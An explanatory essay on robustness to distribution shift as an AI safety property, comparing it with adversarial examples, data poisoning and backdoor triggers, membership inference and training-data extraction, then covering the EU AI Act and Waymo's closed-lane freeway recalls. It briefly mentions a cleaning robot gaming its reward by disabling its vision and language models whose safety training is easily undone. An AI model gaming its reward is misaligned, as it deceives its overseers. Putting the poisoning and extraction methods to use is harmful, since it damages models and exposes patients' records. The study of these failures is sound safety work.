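# Robustness to Distribution Shift as a Safety Property, and Its Links to Security and Privacy Attacks

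## Distribution shift and the attacks it is compared with

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it processes in use. Most deployed systems face some shift, as when a hospital buys software developed on another hospital's patients, or a spam filter built on last year's mail has to sort this year's. Accuracy often falls, sometimes without anyone noticing. For about a decade, AI safety researchers have counted robustness to distribution shift, meaning acceptable behaviour on unfamiliar data, among the things that make a system safe. In a separate line of work, researchers study attacks meant to cause errors or to reveal whose records were in the training data. Some researchers think the two subjects are connected, and that a model that fails under shift is also easier to attack.

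### Learning from one distribution

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from labeled examples. Each example has features, which are the measurements that describe it, and a label, which is the right answer. The developers of a pneumonia classifier, for instance, collect chest X-rays labeled by whether they show pneumonia. An algorithm then searches a family of functions, such as neural networks of a given size, for one that predicts the label from the pixels.

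The search needs a measure of success. Write x for the features, y for the label, f for a candidate function and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction f(x) gets worse. Ideally the developers would minimise the average loss over every patient the classifier will ever see, but they have only n examples. Empirical risk minimisation is the practice of choosing the function with the lowest average loss on those:

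(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is a fair substitute only if the training examples and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Even then, the function will usually do a little better on its training examples than on new ones. The difference between the two average losses is the generalisation gap. A model with a large gap has overfitted, meaning it has stored peculiarities of its training examples along with the general pattern.

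Developers estimate the gap by holding back part of their data as a test set. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this hides distribution shift, because developers usually shuffle the data before splitting it. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled it carefully, so the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. The data a classifier receives in use has not been matched to its training data in this way.

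Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, express a shift as an inequality between joint distributions of features X and labels Y:

P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use

Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution. A function that minimises average loss on the training distribution will not necessarily do well on a different one.

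### How one hospital can differ from another

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well pneumonia classifiers work on X-rays from other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai's images scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai, 0.717 on NIH images and 0.756 on Indiana images. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to distinguish that drop from chance.

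Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, listed four kinds of shift in the computing magazine XRDS (2019). The table gives his definitions in symbols, with an example of each for a classifier that moves from hospital A to hospital B.

| Kind of shift | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of features, P(X) | B's patients are older, so its X-rays look different on the whole, but any given image would have the same correct diagnosis at either hospital |
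| Prior probability shift | The distribution of labels, P(Y) | Pneumonia is much more common among B's patients |
| Concept drift | The distribution of labels given features, P(Y given X) | Radiologists at B call a faint shadow pneumonia, and those at A do not |
| Confounding shift | The distribution of labels given a variable that influences both features and labels | Severe illness raises the chance of pneumonia and also changes the image, because staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. At B the sickest patients are mostly accident victims, and few have pneumonia |

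Covariate shift doesn't change the correct answer for any image, so a model that was correct on every possible image would still be correct after the shift. Real models are reliable only on images similar to their training examples, and the new hospital's images may include kinds that were rare or absent in training.

Prior probability shift, here a change in how common a disease is, can also change the probability of disease given the image. Suppose that a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without, at every hospital. Zech and colleagues found pneumonia on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. At Mount Sinai's rate, an X-ray with the shadow would show pneumonia about 81 times in 100, and at the NIH's rate about 9 times in 100. The four kinds of shift overlap, and a real move between hospitals tends to mix them. Mount Sinai's patients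 were also 16 years older on average than the NIH's, and people read the reports to label the images in Indiana, while software read almost all of them at the other two hospitals.

### Spurious and stable features

A spurious feature predicts the label only in some data, while a stable feature keeps its link with the label across all the data under consideration. Zech and colleagues found that the source hospital was a strong spurious feature when they pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network could use this shortcut, since a second network identified the source correctly for more than 99.9% of the images. The classifier trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The team could not fully establish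 which other differences between the hospitals contributed.

Hospital data leave that sort of doubt, so researchers also build datasets in which they know exactly which feature is spurious. The usual choice is the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with 25% probability, so the shape of a digit predicts the final label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour at random for 20% of images in one training set, 10% in a second, and 90% in the test set.

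Colour is therefore right 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Shape is right 75% of the time in all three. Empirical risk minimisation minimises only the average training error, which favours colour. A network trained this way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. No general rule can exceed 85% across the two training sets combined, so the network must also have memorised some individual examples. A network trained on the same images in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

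The team's remedy, invariant risk minimisation, uses the fact that the colour link is stronger in one training set than in the other. It looks for a representation of the images for which the same final classifier is best in both sets. Shape meets that condition but colour does not. This lowered training accuracy considerably, to 70.8%, but the network kept most of that accuracy in the test, scoring 66.9%.

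The coloured digits are a case of concept drift in Varshney's terms, not covariate shift, although only the inputs visibly change. A red 7 probably has the label 1 in training but more likely has the label 0 in the test, even though the relation between shape and label stays the same. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) makes the same point and adds a version that does qualify as covariate shift. In that version, the digit fully determines the label, the experimenters colour images at random, and a selection step keeps some pairs of colour and digit more often than others. One of the two colours makes up 90% of the images with label 1 in one training set, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A theorem that assumes covariate shift over the whole image does not apply to the original coloured digits.

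### Attacks that cause errors

Varshney described distribution shift as inadvertent. An attack is deliberate, and what the attacker can do depends on what they know and control. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know a model's design but not its parameters.

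An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer, sometimes a particular one. The attacker controls the input at the time the model is used. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the model's loss, then change every pixel in that direction by too little for a person to notice. With black-box access, the attacker can work from the answers to repeated queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also train a substitute model and create adversarial examples for it, since these often fool other models too. Researchers have also fooled a road-sign classifier with physical alterations, using black and white stickers.

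The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs during training and include them with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, though it requires extra computation and usually sacrifices some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial attacks resemble distribution shift in that both present the model with inputs unlike its training data. But a shift changes the whole population of inputs for reasons unrelated to the model, and accuracy under it is an average, whereas an adversary looks for the worst input within a small distance of a normal one.

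In data poisoning, the attacker plants bad examples in the training data and may never see the model. This is easier than it sounds with large models, because developers collect text and images from all over the web, and an attacker can buy a lapsed web address that a data set still lists and put new content there. Some attackers want to ruin the model for everyone, and others want errors on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples share a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and carry the label that the attacker wants. For example, someone could add X-rays with a tiny mark and the label "healthy" to a hospital's training data, and the trained classifier would then label any later X-ray with that mark healthy. A backdoor attacker must be able to tamper with both the training data and the later inputs.

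In 2019, Varshney knew of no real case of a backdoor attack. The incidents that NIST lists are poisoning attacks with no reported trigger. The earliest involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users corrupted it through conversation.

### Attacks that reveal training data

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already holds the record, such as one person's X-ray and diagnosis, and can usually query the model and see how confident its answers are. Learning that a record was in the training data can do harm. If the data came from a clinic for HIV patients, for example, it reveals that the person has HIV. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest method is to compute the loss on the record and guess "member" if it falls below a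 threshold, such as the average training loss. More elaborate methods train shadow models, which imitate the target model but have known training data, to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members.

The usual score for a membership inference attack is the membership advantage, the attacker's true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attacker who says "member" for 70% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.3. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. Many experiments instead report the attack's accuracy on a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, which is one half plus half the advantage. The same attacker would have an accuracy of 65%.

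Training data extraction goes further, because the attacker tries to recover records they do not have. It works mainly on generative models, which produce text or images, and query access can be enough. The attacker gives a language model the opening of a passage, collects many continuations, and uses membership inference to distinguish memorised text from newly generated text. NIST notes that extraction succeeds more often when the attacker already knows more, and that larger models are more susceptible. To measure the risk, researchers insert artificial, easily recognised strings called canaries into the training data and test whether the model can be made to repeat them.

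Differential privacy is the main formal protection against both of these attacks, and it is a property of the training procedure. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are the same except that one contains a single extra record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every S,

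Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability that training produces any particular kind of model, so an attacker can learn little about that person from the model. The probabilities with and without the record differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training, in proportion to how much a single record could otherwise change the result.

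Noise reduces accuracy, so practitioners often accept a large ε. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, which allows a factor of roughly 330 million. Such a loose limit guarantees very little by itself, and NIST recommends that developers also attack their own models to measure how much they actually leak.

### Two separate claims

One claim is that robustness to distribution shift is a safety property, because a system can do harm when conditions change. Liu and colleagues call shift "inherently linked to AI safety". The other claim is that failure under shift makes attacks easier. In *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) defend a version of this claim for membership inference. They argue that models that use every available feature become more exposed when the data change, and that models that use only the causes of the label, the features most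 likely to stay stable, are better protected.

The claim that robustness to distribution shift is a safety property and the claim that it is linked to security and privacy attacks could each be true without the other. A pneumonia classifier might misdiagnose half the patients at a new hospital without disclosing anything about patients at the old one, or it might work well at both and still have memorised particular people's X-rays. Records of accidents in unfamiliar conditions therefore bear only on the first claim. Testing the second requires measuring robustness and attack success on the same models, separately for adversarial examples and privacy attacks. Adversarial examples exploit how sharply a model's answer changes around an input, while membership inference exploits the difference between a model's behaviour on its training records and on other data.

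## The argument that robustness to shift is part of safety

In 2016, researchers made two different arguments that robustness to shift is part of safety. Six people from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley started from the accidents that badly designed AI systems might cause, and an IBM researcher started from a definition of safety that engineers already used for other technologies. Both arguments are conceptual and include no experiments.

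### Shift as a cause of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorts them by where the design went wrong. A designer might choose the wrong objective, for example by rewarding a cleaning robot whenever it sees no mess, which the robot can achieve by disabling its own vision. Or the objective might be right but impractical to check often. Under distribution shift, a system can do harm even with the right objective because it learned from too little data or badly chosen data. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it had never encountered a pet.

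Distribution shift is more dangerous when a model is confident in its mistakes. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its errors, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes from first-hand experience. Other safeguards can depend on that confidence. If a hospital sends radiologists only the X-rays on which its classifier is unsure, they never see the ones it confidently misdiagnoses. A system that controls a power grid might overload it after wrongly concluding, with high confidence, that one region is short of power.

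Safety checks can fail in the same way, because many of them are learned models too. A robot might move only when its vision system classifies the route as clear, but that system also learned from limited data and can miss an unfamiliar obstacle without triggering any warning. So a learned check adds little protection if it was trained on the same data as the system it checks.

Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution of the training data and p∗ for the distribution in use. Developers usually have many labeled examples from p₀ and few or none from p∗. The goal is a model that "performs reasonably" on p∗, which they break into two demands:

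1. The model often performs well on p∗.
2. It "knows when it is performing badly", and ideally it then acts conservatively or asks a person for help.

"Knows" here means that the system reliably signals its own errors, which it can do without performing well. For example, some methods try to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabeled data. Such a method could work even when the new data look nothing like the training data and accurate predictions are hopeless, because it only has to report that the error rate is high. A pneumonia classifier with that ability would be useless at the new hospital but fairly safe, provided that staff had time to act on the warning. Where decisions take milliseconds, nobody can step in, so the system needs a cautious default action.

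### Why covariate shift is untestable

Under covariate shift the correct answer for any given input stays the same, p₀(y given x) = p∗(y given x), and developers can correct for the change in inputs by giving each training example the weight p∗(x)/p₀(x). If 10% of the training X-rays came from portable machines but 50% of those at the new hospital do, each portable X-ray counts 5 times and each of the others about 0.56 times. The weighted average loss then estimates the loss at the new hospital without anyone there having to diagnose any images. The estimate becomes unreliable if the two distributions are far apart. If only 1 in 1,000 training X-rays were portable, each would count 500 times, and the result would depend heavily on a few images.

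Amodei and colleagues also object that the assumption is untestable. Developers can compare the inputs at the two hospitals, because inputs arrive whenever the system is in use, but the assumption is about the correct labels for those inputs, which they don't have. If radiologists at the new hospital count a faint shadow as pneumonia and those at the old one don't, comparing the images won't reveal the disagreement. The classifier keeps making the same mistake until someone collects diagnoses. A hospital could test the assumption by paying radiologists to label a sample of its own X-rays, so it is untestable only for developers without new labels, but developers usually don't have them.

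Other assumptions are easier to check. Suppose developers assume instead that only the amount of pneumonia differs, as in the earlier example of a shadow that appears, at every hospital, on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If a fraction π of the new patients have pneumonia, the share of their X-rays with the shadow must be

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π

A share of 38% would imply that 40% of them have pneumonia. Under the assumption, no value of π gives a share of 90%, so observing that share would refute the assumption without any new diagnoses. According to Amodei and colleagues, however, methods of this kind are even more fragile when the model of the data is wrong.

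They describe the problem using an idea from software engineering, the contract, which specifies what a component requires and what it guarantees in return. Most machine-learning systems have an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rare in practice, so they want weaker contracts that developers can reason about more easily. In linear regression, for example, if the noise averages zero at every value of x, the best coefficients remain the best however the distribution of x changes, so the contract only needs to cover that property of the noise.

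Their paper supports only the claim about safety. It lists security and privacy near the end, alongside fairness, abuse, transparency and policy, as separate problems related to accidents. They expected "fruitful intersection" between these topics and their own but did not argue that a model that fails under shift is easier to attack.

### Safety as less risk and less uncertainty

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) follows engineering research by Möller and Hansson in defining safety as reducing or minimising the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remedy, including ignorance of the probabilities. If tests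 at one hospital show that a classifier misses 2% of pneumonia cases, the hospital can calculate the risk to its patients. Patients at a hospital where nobody has tested the classifier also face epistemic uncertainty.

Empirical risk minimisation deals with the risk, because the average loss on the training examples approaches the expected loss on their distribution as the number of examples grows. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, and the earlier paper give several reasons why this is not enough for safety:

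- The distribution may shift, and sometimes nobody can find out which distribution the training examples came from, which rules out corrections such as reweighting.
- Even with the right distribution, rare kinds of case may be missing from the training data. The model's answers there depend on its inductive bias, meaning the built-in preferences of the algorithm for some functions over others.
- An average says little about a small number of uses. A model with a 1% error rate that diagnoses 10 patients has about a 10% chance of at least one error, and one error in 10 is ten times the promised rate.
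- The loss measures the distance between a prediction and the right answer. It takes no account of who is harmed, although a missed pneumonia is more dangerous for a frail patient than for a healthy one.

Varshney and Alemzadeh count only harms above a threshold as safety issues, so by their definition robustness to shift is a safety property only where errors can seriously hurt people. Varshney divides applications into Type A, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, and Type B, such as choosing the top story on a news site. Type B errors do little harm, and developers can often train and test on billions of clicks, which also reduces uncertainty. A spam filter trained last year may face a severe distribution shift, but Varshney and Alemzadeh don't count a lost email as a safety issue.

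### Four strategies from engineering

Möller and Hansson grouped the ways engineers make things safe into four strategies, and Varshney then looked for a machine-learning version of each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship makers avoid hydrogen. In machine learning the hazard is a spurious feature, which developers can remove if the model is simple enough for people to read, or if they allow only features that cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some of its best features came from contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. The pattern was real but would not last, and the team noticed it because the model was a list of readable rules. Explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design,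 since the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. This strategy may reduce accuracy on the training distribution.

Engineers also build in safety reserves, such as a beam that can carry several times its expected load. For a model, the reserve covers conditions that the developers don't know. Let θ stand for those conditions, R(f, θ) for the expected cost of model f under them, and R∗(θ) for the expected cost of the best model for those conditions. The developers choose the f that minimises one of these quantities:

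max over θ of [R(f, θ) − R∗(θ)], or max over θ of [R(f, θ) / R∗(θ)]

Subtracting or dividing by R∗(θ) matters because some conditions are hard for every model, and the choice shouldn't depend on losses that nobody could avoid. Here is an invented example with three models and two possible conditions at a new hospital:

| Model | Cost if the patients resemble the old hospital's | Cost if they are much sicker | Largest excess over the best model |
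|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the old patients | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Tuned to sicker patients | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Compromise | 15 | 30 | 10 |

Training on the old hospital's data would favour the model tuned to its patients, which has a harm of 10 there. The safety reserve favours the compromise, whose harm is never more than 10 above that of the best available model. The ratio also favours the compromise, since its harm is at most 1.5 times that of the best model, while the other two reach 3 and 4 times. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply a similar ratio to fairness, for example by requiring that the expected harm to a protected group be at most 5/4 of the harm to everyone else.

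A system that fails safely remains harmless when it stops working, like an electrical fuse. The machine-learning version is the reject option, in which a model declines to answer and a person decides. Developers usually set it to trigger when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes. Varshney points out that this works only where there are plenty of training examples. In regions with none, the boundary's position is little more than a guess, and an input far from it can still be unlike anything the model was trained on. He recommends that a person examine every rare combination of features, however confident the model is. The resignation data included one such case, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data.

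Procedural safeguards work outside the model, through audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney also includes software that guides non-specialists in choosing training data and tests, and openness about both code and data. Publishing only the code is not enough because a learned model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code.

### Mismatch by accident and on purpose

The formal definition of safety in terms of risk and uncertainty comes from the 2016 papers. Varshney's 2019 article in XRDS, which introduced the four kinds of shift, does not repeat that definition but adds a connection to security. It treats inadvertent data set shift and deliberate data poisoning as two versions of one problem, a training distribution that differs from the desired one. Poisoning can be worse because an adversary needs only a few carefully designed examples.

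Unfairness is a third kind of mismatch. Training data can match the world perfectly and still differ from the desired distribution if the world systematically disadvantages some people.

Since the problems have the same form, they share some remedies. Developers can reweight the training data toward the desired distribution, and many defences against poisoning do this by giving suspicious examples a weight of zero. When the desired distribution is uncertain, developers can choose the model with the highest minimum accuracy across several distributions. But a shared remedy doesn't show that the same models are vulnerable to both problems. A classifier that does badly at a new hospital may have learned from clean data, and the analogy gives no reason to expect it to be easier to poison than another classifier.

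### The Bayesian objection

Some decision theorists think that probabilities can represent every kind of uncertainty, a view that Varshney and Alemzadeh mention and set aside without much argument. A Bayesian, who assigns a probability to anything unknown, would say that the hospital in the table should estimate how likely its patients are to be much sicker and then minimise the expected cost. The model tuned to the old patients is best if that probability is below 1 in 7, the model tuned to sicker patients is best if it is above 5 in 7, and the compromise is best in between. On this view there is only risk, and "epistemic uncertainty" is a name for probabilities that nobody has yet estimated. The Bayesian can also point out that the safety reserve ignores probabilities, so it would recommend the compromise even if the chance of sicker patients were one in a million.

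This is a good objection to treating uncertainty as a separate quantity, but it doesn't justify ordinary training. A Bayesian who was certain that p∗ equals p₀ would minimise the average loss on the training data, but hardly anyone is certain of that. A Bayesian should therefore agree that empirical risk minimisation leaves out something that matters for safety.

The Bayesian calculation also depends on a complete list of possibilities. Amodei and colleagues warn that nature is often more complicated than any family of models that people write down. Even if the family contained every computer program, finite data would only allow learning among programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature might be longer. The safety reserve has the same weakness, because its maximum covers only the conditions that someone included in θ. For example, if the new hospital mostly treats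 children, neither method helps unless the developers foresaw it. This is a practical reason for the reject option and other ways of failing safely, whichever side is right about probability.

### The objection that robustness is only capability

More accurate models usually make fewer errors on unfamiliar data too, so one could argue that robustness is just capability, and that calling it safety makes ordinary progress sound more responsible than it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability across dozens of models. For image classifiers, the measure of capability was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Its rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, was 97.9%. For comparison, scores on the mathematics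 parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Improving ordinary accuracy would therefore very probably improve this kind of robustness as well, even if nobody was trying to.

The result is much weaker for the demand that a model signal its own errors. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was only 15.2% for image classifiers and 20.1% for chat models, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. But the Brier score, another common calibration measure, also rewards accuracy, and it correlated with accuracy at more than 95%. Ren and colleagues also measured calibration on ordinary test data, while Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, regard calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge.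 This evidence therefore bears only indirectly on behaviour under shift. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that robustness is irrelevant to safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could do more harm in the wrong hands. They would reserve the term "safety research" for work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. But for a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier will harm its patients, it makes no difference whether better robustness came from a safety team or from a larger model.

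Another reply concerns systems that have learned to follow rules as well as perform tasks. Shift might damage their rule-following and leave their abilities intact. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises this possibility for language models, citing research in which people easily undid safety training. A model that stays skilled but stops following its rules could be more dangerous than one that gets worse at everything. Ren and colleagues list the same idea among intuitive arguments they don't trust without measurements, and *You Are What You Eat* concedes that researchers know little about which learned structures survive which changes in the data.

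### The objection that shift is too broad

"Shift" covers an older patient population, a new disease and a change in what doctors mean by a diagnosis, so robustness to all of these may not be a single property. Liu and colleagues account for this variety by pairing six causes of shift with particular safety topics.

| Cause of shift | What changes | Paired safety topics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias | Which inputs get into the data | Wider access to AI research, through smaller training sets |
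| Group selection bias | The proportions of different groups | Equal average loss across groups |
| Environmental change | The link between a spurious feature and the label | Fairness, interpretability, alignment and backdoor poisoning |
| Content change | The correlations among features | Interpretability |
| Generalised label shift | The mix of labels, while some features look the same for any given label | Equal error rates across groups |
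| Open-set label shift | New labels appear that were absent in training | Measuring uncertainty |

The scheme isn't one-to-one, though they call it "one-to-one aligned". Environmental change is paired with four topics, and fairness and interpretability each appear in more than one row. Some pairings are also only loosely about safety. A lack of wider access to AI research, for example, is not a harmful event in Varshney's sense, though wider access may be desirable.

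Pairing environmental change with backdoors is more exact than Varshney's analogy. A trigger predicts the attacker's chosen label only in the poisoned data, so it is a spurious feature by definition, and methods that remove spurious features might also remove backdoors. The scheme includes no other attacks, so it doesn't connect shift with membership inference.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "robustness" still more broadly, to cover both rare events and adversaries, and suggest that researchers might one day unify the two. The measurements in *Safetywashing* are evidence against this. Among the image classifiers, more accurate models did better on the hard natural photographs but tended to do worse against adversarial examples, with a correlation of −41.8%.

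So the objection succeeds against anyone who calls a model "robust" without saying to what. It doesn't refute the argument from accidents, which only requires testing, for each shift separately, whether the model still performs acceptably and, if not, whether it gives a warning. For example, a developer can state that a classifier kept its accuracy at five hospitals where between 1% and 35% of X-rays showed pneumonia. A buyer can check that statement and see that it doesn't cover children or a new disease.

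### Robustness in European law

The EU AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists robot-assisted surgery, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

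Article 15 doesn't mention distribution shift, but its fourth paragraph calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that arise in the environment where they operate, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* of the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds "unexpected situations" and mentions mechanisms for safely interrupting a system, which resemble Varshney's third strategy, failing safely. The article's fifth paragraph covers data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article thus covers both accidents and attacks, but it sets separate duties for them and doesn't assume that one leads to the other.

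Researchers generally interpret Article 15 of the EU AI Act as covering distribution shift. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines robustness as performance on examples whose distribution differs from the training distribution, and treats that as the subject of Article 15. It also notes that the OECD had taken up robustness in its 2019 policy work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the duty into checks that an auditor could carry out, such as whether the provider monitors its data for drift. But the article doesn't give a number for an appropriate level of robustness. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Act also leaves open what counts as an appropriate benchmark and who should create and maintain one. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the provisions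 and gaps between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply to anyone. High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include a pneumonia classifier. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

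The Act covers systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for systems that public authorities use. A private company could therefore keep using an old model with an unchanged design, and Article 15 would not apply even as the model's input data drifted further from its training data.

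## Records of deployed systems that met unfamiliar conditions

Robotaxis and hospital alarms both fall under the engineering definition of safety, because their errors can seriously hurt people and nobody knows in advance how often those errors will happen. Public records describe failures of both that involved no attacker. These records show that deployed systems do fail in unfamiliar conditions, but they seldom establish that the conditions caused the failures.

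### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began selling driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Until then its passengers had travelled on ordinary streets. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that one of the company's chief executives said "the edge cases are different" on freeways, and that an engineering director gave construction and police activity as examples.

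In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall notice it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

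The update did not solve the problem. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, citing the company's later filings, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that the company then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. By the end of the month Waymo had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, but it had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem.

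The recall notice gives two possible faults, joined by "and/or". The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Distribution shift is an obvious explanation for the first fault, because closures are rare and look different on a freeway, and software that has seen few of them may not recognise one. In the second case, a car could identify the cones correctly and still drive between them because its software ranked something else as more dangerous. That would be a design fault, and it could occur on a road the developers knew well.

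Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down near a suspected construction zone, so even if it had worked completely, it would not have shown which fault mattered. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures, which suggests a simpler explanation for the Phoenix incidents, that the closures were scheduled but the cars did not have the schedule.

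Incidents that continue after a repair do not necessarily point to distribution shift, even though a developer can correct a rule more easily than it can supply experience of rare situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then set off too early. Those cars had responded to the bus, so failed recognition is probably not the explanation. Yet most of the violations that the regulator is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

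In a similar collision in May 2026, a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop at an intersection but failed to stay stopped after something blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who briefly lost sight of the officer would still remember the instruction. The software probably did not retain it, although the public accounts don't settle the cause.

### A good average and a dangerous exception

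Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for the human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%.

This does not conflict with the ban, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo had too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so the 82% is not evidence about freeway driving. It is not evidence about driving in snow either, because snow rarely falls in the cities in the comparison.

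Including the closed lanes would barely have changed the result. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. If all 24 closed-lane incidents described above had ended in an injury, the total would have risen to 206, or 0.76 per million miles, and Waymo would still have had about 80% fewer injury crashes than the human drivers. A couple of dozen unusual situations have little effect on an average over hundreds of millions of miles, even if the cars handle every one badly.

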